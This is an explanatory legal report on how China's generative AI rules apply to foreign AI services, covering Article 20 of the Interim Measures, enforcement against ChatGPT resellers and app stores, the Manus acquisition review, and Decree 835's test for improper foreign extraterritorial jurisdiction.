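# China's rules for foreign AI services and its response to foreign AI regulation

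## Which foreign AI services do China's 2023 rules cover?

China regulates generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, chiefly through rules for the companies that offer it to users. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and, despite their name, remain in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other central government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists them among the seven regulations (one still a draft) that form the basic framework of Chinese AI law.

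Many of the best-known AI services come from companies outside China. Whether Chinese rules bind those companies depends on the older question of when a state may regulate a company based abroad.

States usually regulate a company on one of three grounds. The company may be established on the state's territory, as a French bank is in France. It may serve users there, wherever its head office is; a foreign airline that lands in Tokyo, for example, has to follow Japanese safety rules. Or its conduct abroad may have effects in the state, as when a competition authority fines foreign firms for a price-fixing deal that raised prices in its own market. The third ground causes the most disputes because almost any conduct can be said to have effects in some other country.

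An extraterritorial rule is one that a state applies to people, companies or conduct outside its territory. Such rules are much easier to write than to enforce. Chinese officials cannot inspect a server in San Francisco without American consent, and that limit explains a good deal about how the Interim Measures treat foreign services.

### Services for "the public"

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a database copy of a translation by China Law Translate. Coverage under the article does not depend on the company's nationality or where its servers are. The Chinese word for "outside the borders", 境外, includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, according to a translator's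 note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of China's current safety standard for these services. A Hong Kong company with mainland users is therefore an overseas provider too.

Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the mainland public. The CAC's first draft, published in April 2023, had no such exemption. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023) compares the two versions and shows that the draft already applied to services for the public in China, but named the development of AI products alongside their use.

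No article of the rules defines "the public". In the government's explanatory interview, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the answer about scope repeats Article 2 almost word for word. In *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023) expected officials to decide case by case.

The most useful attempt to fill the gap is *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by Xie and Zhao (2023), two Han Kun lawyers. Xie also co-wrote the 2026 survey. They consider an app for consumers to be plainly for the public. A company that sells only to businesses is not automatically exempt, because a business customer may offer the tool to its own customers, for instance as a help-desk bot. A test version may also count once enough people are using it. These are practitioners' predictions about the regulator, and Article 2 could be read more narrowly.

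Article 22 defines a provider broadly, as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service. This includes offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another company's model. Luo and colleagues concluded that both the developer of a model and the company that builds a consumer product on it could be providers of the same service.

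### What an overseas provider would have to do

A foreign company that wanted to comply would have to uphold "Core Socialist Values" under Article 4, which bars output that, among other things, incites subversion of the state, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. The article also requires providers to take steps against discrimination and respect intellectual property. Article 9 holds providers responsible as producers of online information, even when a user wrote the prompt that led to the output. If a provider discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report the matter to the authorities.

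Article 17 adds the heaviest burden, requiring a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures do not define that phrase. Xie and Zhao take its meaning from a 2018 regulation that lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and other channels through which people express opinions or organise. They advise reading the phrase broadly, since a service open to unspecified users may qualify. On that reading, a general-purpose chatbot would have to file.

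A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lays out the route:

- The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and collects a form.
- It assembles a security assessment, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
- It hands over test accounts, some with the moderation filter switched on and some with it off.
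- The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If the model passes, the file goes up to the national CAC for a second review, and the company receives a filing number.

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That notice and the Guangzhou guide both direct applicants to their local office. Neither describes a route for a company with no mainland address, so it is unclear where an overseas provider would apply.

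A foreign company would probably have to change its product to pass the tests. Under the standard that CSET translated, in force since November 2025, at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, the first of which is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. A model also can't pass by refusing every question about China, because the recommended test bank includes questions that it should not refuse, and these must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

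Two other articles are particularly relevant to foreign companies. Article 19 lets regulators inspect a service and requires the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but an American laboratory might still hesitate. Article 23 requires providers to hold any permits that other laws demand, and foreign investors to obey the law on foreign investment. According to *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), there was no permit requirement or investment limit specific to generative AI when the Interim Measures came out. However, an AI service that also operated in a related business, such as value-added telecommunications, online video or internet culture, would face the limits on that business.

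### Article 20: what happens to a foreign service that does not comply

Article 20 applies when a company outside the mainland provides a generative AI service to people inside it and the service does not comply with Chinese laws, administrative regulations or the Interim Measures. The CAC then notifies certain bodies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to deal with the service.

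Accounts differ on who receives the notice. Under the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the CAC "shall notify" (应当通知) the "relevant bodies" (有关机构), which then take the measures. The Library of Congress' *China*, a legal bulletin from July 2023, also has "relevant bodies". Data Protection Report (2023), a blog of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, instead says the CAC can inform the overseas providers, who would then take the measures themselves. The Chinese text does not support this, because the drafters used a defined word for a provider, 提供者, from Article 7 onward but not for the recipient of this notice. The blog's "can" is also weaker than the Chinese "shall", which on paper gives the CAC no choice once it finds a breach.

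Neither the bodies nor the measures are defined. Elsewhere the Interim Measures call government agencies "departments" (部门), and the looser word "bodies" might well include telecoms carriers or other companies that control access to a service. Duan and colleagues read the article as a power to block foreign websites and apps. Luo and colleagues agreed that blocking was the likely sanction, but added that Article 20 gives Chinese regulators no authority over the overseas provider itself, such as a power to audit it. Providers still face indirect pressure to comply if they want to stay in the Chinese market.

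Article 21, the penalty clause, differs from Article 20 because it acts on the provider. Regulators must first apply existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law (which China has since amended) and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those statutes don't cover the violation, regulators may issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 doesn't require regulators to warn the overseas provider or give it time to correct the fault. Nothing in Article 21 exempts overseas providers, and the definition in Article 22 has no geographical limit, so on the wording both articles could apply to the same company. But a penalty is hard to collect from a company with no people or property in China, whereas regulators can have a service blocked without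 the company's cooperation.

The drafting history supports the same reading. Cai's comparison shows that the April 2023 draft had no article on services from abroad. Article 20 of that draft set out penalties, including fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000 at the time) if a provider refused to correct a fault or the case was serious. In the final version, the CAC dropped that fine, moved the penalties to Article 21 and made the new rule on foreign services Article 20. Fines remained available under the other statutes.

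Article 20 does not ban foreign AI. It names no country and applies when a service does not comply with Chinese law. Data Protection Report inferred that an overseas provider that follows Chinese law may serve Chinese users. *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg* (Luo and Dan, 2023) likewise found no explicit prohibition on Chinese companies or consumers using offshore services. The absence of a legal ban does not establish how open the market is to a foreign company that tries to comply.

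### Four cases

If an American company runs a chatbot that anyone in China can open in a browser, it serves the mainland public, so Article 2 covers it even if the company has no staff or servers in the country. Without a filing, it is exposed to Article 20. It is unclear how much a company must do before it "provides" a service to people in China. A company might block Chinese internet addresses and exclude China in its terms of use, but still have mainland users who get in through a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. The word "provides" suggests that such a company is not providing a service to those users, but the Interim Measures contain no test of intent, language or payment to settle this.

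Regulators can more easily act against a Chinese app that resells a US model to the public, because its developer is in China. Xie and Zhao treat a company that calls someone else's model through an API, or wraps it in its own product, as a likely provider. Duan and colleagues expected regulators to punish such a company under Article 21 if it broke the rules. In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, stated in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024) that a provider building on a third party's foundation model should use one that has a filing. The 2025 standard's requirements for training data, models and safety measures include no such clause.

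The filing system also favors apps built on filed models. The CAC offers a lighter procedure, registration, to apps that directly call a filed model. An app built on an unfiled US model does not qualify. Its developer would presumably need to complete a full filing for a model it did not build and whose training data it may be unable to describe. It is unclear whether the US company that built the model must also comply, because the Interim Measures do not divide the duties between the two companies. The rules may apply differently to a downloadable model, because the Chinese company can run it on its own machines and no service is provided from abroad. Luo and Dan observed in August 2023 that leading Chinese cloud companies were already offering foreign open-source models to developers.

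The exemption in Article 2 covers a Chinese manufacturer that lets only its own engineers use a foreign model. Such purely internal use should fall outside Article 20 as well. Article 20 refers to services provided "to the mainland" without repeating the words "the public", but Article 2 defines "generative AI services" as services for the public. Other laws, such as those on sending data abroad, still apply. The manufacturer would lose its exemption if it used the same model in a customer help desk. A foreign supplier that sells access to a single Chinese company is probably not serving the public, but one that sells to ten thousand through an open sign-up page might be. No article defines the boundary between these cases.

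A Chinese company that builds a chatbot in Shanghai and offers it only to users abroad is outside the Interim Measures, because they cover services offered to mainland users, wherever the company is established. If it opens the same chatbot to mainland users, the rules apply to that part of its business. Other Chinese rules do apply to activity inside the country. Xie and colleagues describe ethics-review rules from March 2026 that cover companies carrying out AI research and development in China. Export law may also matter, since in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the controls were aimed at transferring the underlying technology or installing it on servers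 overseas, and would not cover foreign users' access through a website, app or API.

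## How does China enforce its rules against foreign AI?

China restricted access to foreign chatbots before it had any rules written for generative AI. The American company OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, and by April 2023 China had also blocked the ChatGPT website, as Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune. The Interim Measures took effect that August, so the authorities evidently did not need Article 20 to block a foreign AI service.

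Regulators also gave instructions to Chinese companies that could pass ChatGPT on to users. On 22 February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that they had told Tencent, which runs WeChat, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, directly or through third parties. Both companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own. The Business Post's *Don't offer ChatGPT services* (2023) relayed the story, which relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. At the time, dozens of small apps inside WeChat claimed to offer ChatGPT. Tencent suspended several, whether they really used ChatGPT or only imitated it, according to Tech Wire Asia (2023). One of Nikkei's sources said that some users were bound to ask politically sensitive questions and that the platform would be held responsible for the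 replies. Neither account gives a legal basis for the instruction.

### App stores and resellers

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps with ChatGPT-like services from its China store, including one that had ranked ninth on the store's paid chart. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* attributes the count to the analytics platform Qimai. Xie and Zhao, who do not name Apple, date the announcement to 31 July and put the number at nearly 100.

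Apple's stated legal ground was China's "deep synthesis" rules, which had applied since January 2023 and cover technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Apple told developers that such services needed permits to operate in China, including a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In the version of the notice that Xie and Zhao quote, Apple added that its own review had linked the app to ChatGPT and found no such permits. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, quotes Apple as saying it acted "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". It is therefore unclear whether regulators gave Apple a list of apps or Apple drew one up under a more general order.

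Few developers could have had all their paperwork ready. The deep synthesis rules also required many services to file their algorithms with the CAC, and by late August the CAC had published only one list of these filings, with 41 entries. Xie and Zhao say the wait is usually two to three months.

Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot app that the Chinese company iFlytek had built on its own model. The app returned about 12 hours later, after what iFlytek called an update. TechNode contrasts Spark with OpenCat, a popular app that ran on ChatGPT and had no ministry licence. Unlike iFlytek, OpenCat's developer did not control the model it had to answer for. A person close to the regulators told a Chinese news outlet that the removed apps fell short in how they collected and used data, and that most would need a long time to return.

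By 2024 regulators could apply the Interim Measures directly. That summer the CAC's branch in the southwestern city of Chongqing publicly named Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites, for providing ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment". The branch summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to cut off access at once. The CAC and other local authorities had punished several website operators for similar offences in the first half of the year, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. The missing assessment matches the one required by Article 17. Feng mentions no fine in the Chongqing case, and an order to correct the fault is among the milder sanctions in Article 21. Chongqing's regulators have also penalised four AI providers under the two main sources of law together,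 the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to an undated MLex notice, *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

On 6 February 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation publicised fines for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services that look similar but were based on unfair-competition law. National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) gives a translation. A Shanghai company had sold memberships through a WeChat account called "ChatGPT Online", which used a close copy of OpenAI's logo. The local market regulator fined it 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,000) for confusing consumers. Two other companies had promoted "DeepSeek" installation tools under the name and logo of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with which they had no connection. Regulators fined one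 5,000 yuan and the other 30,000.

The Shanghai case is poor evidence of a campaign against foreign AI. The account ran on OpenAI's model through its API, but the law firm Kangxin Partners concluded in *Riding the Coattails of ChatGPT?* (2026) that the regulator objected to how the company promoted the service, not to its use of the API. The account also operated only from December 2022 to February 2023, before the Interim Measures existed. In effect, Chinese regulators protected an American brand from a local imitator just as they protected a Chinese one.

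In the other three episodes, whoever wanted to stop mainland users from reaching ChatGPT put pressure on a platform, an app store or a website operator inside China. No account mentions a penalty on OpenAI. These intermediaries have more to lose, and Chinese law gives regulators direct power over them. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, regulators can fine an app distribution service that neglects its security duties 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). They can also suspend its business.

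Blocking a website affects the foreign developer's service, even if the developer isn't fined. Published cases may overstate the pattern, because they are the ones that officials chose to publicise or journalists happened to find. A case against a local operator is a better public warning than a quiet instruction to a network carrier, so officials have more reason to publicise it.

Most Chinese enforcement on AI concerns Chinese products. In July 2026 the CAC announced the first results of a campaign against abuses in AI applications. It had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists only Chinese companies in connection with the campaign: Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek.

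### Why no known case names Article 20

No known published action cites Article 20 of the Interim Measures. The CAC may still have used it, because the article does not require the CAC to publish the notices it sends.

But the CAC may also have had little occasion to use it, since the best-known American developers refuse to serve the mainland. On 9 July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access to its API from places it did not support, including the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao as well as Iran, North Korea and Russia. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not officially support mainland users either. A user in Shanghai who can't open ChatGPT faces both the government's barrier and the company's, and removing one would leave the other in place.

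Many Chinese developers still reach Claude and GPT through a grey market of "relay services", intermediaries that offer many models through a single interface. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned that some of these operators lacked proper qualifications and kept user data without adequate encryption. It was worried that data could leak or leave the country without authorisation. The ministry acknowledged that some operators were legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) describes the warning as a sign that Beijing was widening its attention from AI developers to the businesses that connect users to their models.

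Anthropic was also trying to close some of the same routes. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how the company had stepped up its detection of users in China by July 2026, after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Because Anthropic was blocking access too, it is hard to tell how strictly China would apply Article 20 on its own. A clearer test would be how China treated a large foreign provider that openly sought mainland users and did not file.

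### Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 January 2026, Article 77 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law has made overseas organisations and individuals legally liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. The earlier version, Article 75, covered only attacks, intrusions and other harmful acts against critical information infrastructure, the networks on which essential services depend, and only when the consequences were serious (the Library of Congress compares the two versions). Liability no longer depends on the consequences, but the Ministry of Public Security and other central departments may freeze a foreign party's assets or take "other necessary measures" only if the consequences are serious.

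An AI provider could thus face a freeze only if its activity abroad endangered cybersecurity in China and did serious damage. The amendment defines neither condition. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) notes that the wider wording could lead to more enforcement against parties abroad, and the firm advises foreign companies to review whether their activities could endanger China's cybersecurity.

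Article 77 would apply most clearly if a foreign company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into Chinese networks and stole data on a large scale. Another article of the law, on operators that neglect their security duties, lists large-scale data leaks and partial loss of function in critical infrastructure as examples of severe consequences. Officials could well use the same examples when applying Article 77. It is less clear what would happen if a criminal used a foreign model for the break-in. Article 77 has no test of intent or knowledge, and it does not specify whether the provider or only the criminal "engages in" the dangerous activity.

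The case against an overseas provider would be much weaker if it only let mainland users chat with an unfiled model. This would breach the Interim Measures, but the missing filing would not in itself damage a network or expose anyone's data. Officials could try to stretch the article to cover the provider by pointing out that the Cybersecurity Law also penalises operators that fail to stop the spread of prohibited information. They would still have to show serious consequences before freezing any assets.

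A freeze also requires assets that China can reach. Apple has a lot to lose because it built a data centre in Guizhou province for its Chinese users' iCloud data. An AI laboratory that stays out of the Chinese market may have few or no assets there.

The amended law also has an Article 20 about AI, which is easy to confuse with Article 20 of the Interim Measures. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring. It gives the CAC no power to act against foreign services.

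### The Manus review

China's intervention in Meta's purchase of Manus also reached abroad, but it concerned who could own a technology with Chinese roots. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

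Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced on 8 January that it would examine the deal with other departments, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cited a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Meta maintained that the deal complied with the law.

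On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told all parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). The decision came from the commission's office for security reviews of foreign investment (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). The legal basis was therefore investment law, not the Interim Measures or the Cybersecurity Law.

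The order worked even though Manus was in Singapore and Meta in California. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the acquisition. The founders were back in control by 1 September, but *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) described the ownership as unsettled, with Tencent in talks to become the largest shareholder.

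If the Reuters account is right, Beijing had leverage over Manus that it lacks over OpenAI, because Manus's founders were in China and could not leave. The export controls proposed in October 2026 would let the government step in earlier, before a technology goes abroad. ChinaTechNews reported that, days after the proposal, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

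## When does China accept that one country's rules may reach another's companies?

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative, published two months after the Interim Measures took effect, is a general statement on how countries should govern AI and the companies that sell it. Five days later, China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), which the UN circulated as document A/78/565.

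The Initiative is a non-binding statement of policy, and China presents its points as things it "would like to suggest". It is still useful evidence of what Beijing considers fair, and other governments can quote it back to Chinese officials.

### What the Initiative accepts and what it opposes

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says countries should respect one another's sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" when supplying AI products and services. The clause makes no exception for laws that are strict or that the supplier's government dislikes. On this principle, suppliers follow the rules of the country where their users are, so an American developer should obey Chinese law in China and a Chinese developer should obey EU law in Germany. Article 20 of the Interim Measures, which allows the CAC to have a non-compliant foreign service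 blocked, is consistent with this principle.

The Initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, links this language to US export controls on advanced chips. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs". Huang takes this as a reference to the chip controls too.

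China can hold both positions without contradicting itself. A rule for everyone who serves the EU market sets the conditions a Chinese developer must meet to sell there, while an export control can stop the same developer from buying chips regardless of its conduct.

The Initiative has no rule for deciding how to treat a country's ban on Chinese AI services. A Chinese supplier should obey the ban because it is that country's law, but Beijing could also call it a barrier or the work of an exclusive group. The Initiative's non-discrimination clause concerns bias in data and products, not access to markets.

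The Initiative also calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". This would shield both China's content rules from foreign criticism and the EU's rules from Chinese criticism. The Initiative supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Huang points out that developing countries have more say at the UN than in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

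China followed the Initiative with its Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan doesn't appear to have changed China's position on jurisdiction. Another translation, China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists "respecting sovereignty" among the plan's principles. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by the American standards body ANSI, summarises the plan's 13 points, which give practical steps to carry out the 2023 Initiative in areas such as infrastructure, data quality and international cooperation. Global Times (2025) reported that China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on the day the plan was published, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. A further plan in July 2026 covered data, computing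 power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### Decree 835

None of these documents gives a test for when a foreign rule reaches too far. China put such a test into law in April 2026 with State Council Decree 835, which has 20 articles on countering "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign states. Some official English texts translate the Chinese word 不当 as "unlawful", but it means "improper", which is weaker. Chinese officials also use "long-arm jurisdiction" as a critical term for foreign rules, mostly American, that apply to Chinese companies abroad.

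Sources disagree about when the decree took effect. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* gives 7 April, while Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) gives 13 April. According to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese information centre on trade controls, the State Council made the decree on 7 April and published it on 13 April. It took effect on publication, so 13 April is the better date. The law firms' dates for Decree 834, a companion decree on supply chains, also differ by a week (31 March and 7 April), presumably for the same reason.

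Article 4 allows the Chinese government to exercise jurisdiction abroad over conduct with an "appropriate nexus to China", in the translation that accompanies Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). It may do so under Chinese law, treaties or the principle of reciprocity, which means treating other states as they treat China. If another state claims jurisdiction over the same conduct, the two governments "may" settle the matter by treaty, diplomacy or talks between their regulators. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering*, regard the decree as the first express affirmation of China's extraterritorial jurisdiction. Individual statutes had already claimed it in their own fields, as Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law does.

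Article 6 deals with the reach of other states. The Ministry of Justice, working with other agencies, decides whether a foreign measure is improper, and companies or individuals can ask it to look into one. Officials have to weigh four things together:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of relations between states;
- whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the country that is claiming jurisdiction over it;
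- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development, or harms the lawful interests of Chinese people and organisations;
- any other factor that they ought to consider.

The article does not say how many of these a measure has to fail. If the ministry finds a measure improper, it may announce this publicly, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations with a genuine need to comply can apply for permission to do so within a set scope. The ban covers "any organization or individual", but the article offers the exemption only to Chinese ones, so a European subsidiary or a foreign law firm might be unable to apply.

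China can put foreign companies and individuals that help to carry out an improper measure on a Malicious Entity List, and then freeze their assets in China, refuse them visas, restrict their trade or stop data from going to them. The international law firm CMS notes in its analysis, *State Council Decree 835*, that these penalties can extend to companies that a listed party controls. Under Article 13, China can also order particular companies not to comply with a measure, and Article 14 lets Chinese companies sue for losses. CMS found no public use of either the list or the Article 13 orders, and no public example of an exemption.

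### The Nuctech and JD.com decisions

China first used the decree in May 2026, over an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission investigate whether money from a non-EU government gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe. In April 2024 EU officials raided Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for staff emails, many of them on servers at the company's headquarters in China. Nuctech went to the EU courts and lost. According to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash*, the courts ruled that the Commission could demand anything the European offices could technically open, and that Chinese law did not excuse a refusal.

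On 15 May the Ministry of Justice declared the EU's "cross-border investigative actions" against Chinese entities in the case improper and forbade anyone to assist with those actions. Its spokesperson objected to demands for "broad and unnecessary information located within China". MOFCOM added that the EU had forced Chinese banks to cooperate and sought a large amount of information unrelated to the investigation.

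The next case involved JD.com, an online retailer. The Commission was investigating its proposed takeover of Ceconomy, a German electronics retailer, under the same regulation. The ministry's announcement of 19 August followed the Nuctech one closely, and Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports the same complaint about requests for extensive and unnecessary information in China. CMS stresses that in the announcement the ministry neither questioned the EU's jurisdiction to review the deal nor tried to stop the investigation. The ministry also did not identify which requests went too far, so JD.com's banks, suppliers and advisers have to guess.

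Chinese officials' complaints went further than these decisions. In the Nuctech case, the justice ministry's spokesperson also called the Foreign Subsidies Regulation discriminatory and protectionist. But the ministry did not declare the regulation itself improper, so a Chinese company can still obey most of it without breaching the decree.

Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, traces the conflict to two views of which country has authority over data. The Commission addressed its request to Nuctech companies registered in the EU and treats the location of their emails as an internal company matter. Beijing considers a demand for data on a server in China to be a demand on China's territory. Both views have some logic. Under a rule based only on location, a company could escape an investigation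 by moving its files. But if access alone were enough, regulators could obtain the records of an entire corporate group through one office in Warsaw.

The decree is unlikely to stop the Commission. Mei expects the EU to disregard the announcement, and Geopolitechs points to trade cases in which the Commission assumed the worst when evidence was missing. In a 2017 steel case, Chinese state banks withheld their loan files and the Commission treated the loans as subsidies. A Chinese company may still lose in European courts, even though it can now show judges an explicit order from its government.

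Neither decision concerns AI regulation, and China is not known to have made a similar decision about an AI measure since. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) described only the Nuctech and JD.com cases. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) reports that the US government also counted only those two in an advisory of 30 November.

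Rules from 2021 give MOFCOM a separate power to block foreign measures. The ministry issued its first order under them in May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026). That order did not concern AI either.

### Does China claim a reach that it denies to others?

Article 4 is open to a charge of double standards because it claims jurisdiction abroad in a decree against other states' jurisdiction abroad. A law on ethnic unity drew the same charge in June 2026 because its Article 63 holds people and organisations overseas liable for separatism aimed at China. According to Xinhua's *Chinese law holding overseas ethnic separatists accountable justified* (2026), Vice Minister of Justice Hu Weilie denied that this was long-arm jurisdiction and called it lawful and in line with common practice worldwide.

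The wording of Decree 835 only partly supports the charge. Articles 4 and 6 use the same Chinese word, 适当 ("appropriate"), for the connection that China needs and the connection that a foreign state needs. But the Chinese government applies the test in both cases. Officials must also ask whether a foreign measure harms China, while Article 4 does not require them to ask whether a Chinese measure harms anyone else. Because Article 4 allows action on the basis of reciprocity, China could cite the practices it objects to as grounds for extending its own reach.

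The EU Chamber of Commerce in China also complained of the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion" and said that it went far beyond similar Western laws, according to Liang, in *How China is reinforcing its 'legal shield' against foreign pressure*. The US advisory, which the State Department issued with two other agencies, covered Decree 835 and five other decrees. "China will claim that these are routine measures; they are not," the agencies wrote, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*. They objected that a company could face punishment in China for obeying American law, and warned that Decree 835 might cover conduct outside China.

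MOFCOM replied on 1 December. In Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says the rules are defensive, target no particular country, and draw on other countries' laws and prevailing international practice. The spokesperson also says that companies that obey Chinese law have "nothing to worry about".

"Defensive" fairly describes Article 6, which applies only after a foreign state has acted, but not Article 4, which lets China act abroad even when there is no foreign measure to answer. As MOFCOM says, the decree names no country, although both decisions so far have gone against the EU.

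French and EU laws support the appeal to international practice. France had a law against handing certain documents to foreign courts long before China did. Geopolitechs recounts the 1987 *Aérospatiale* case, in which the US Supreme Court held that such a law did not stop American judges from demanding the documents. Since 1996, the EU has had a blocking statute that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, lets them apply for exemptions and allows them to recover losses, much as Decree 835 does.

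However, the EU statute has an annex listing the foreign laws that companies must not obey, while White & Case note that Decree 835 lists none. Companies learn that a measure is improper when the ministry announces it, and after the JD.com decision they still could not tell which requests the ministry meant. The EU Chamber's complaint about discretion is therefore well founded. MOFCOM's assurance to law-abiding companies does little for a company that cannot obey both Chinese and European law.

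### An illustration: training records held in China

No known case under the decree involves AI, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a Chinese developer sells a chatbot in the EU, and the European Commission asks for the model's training records, which are on servers in China.

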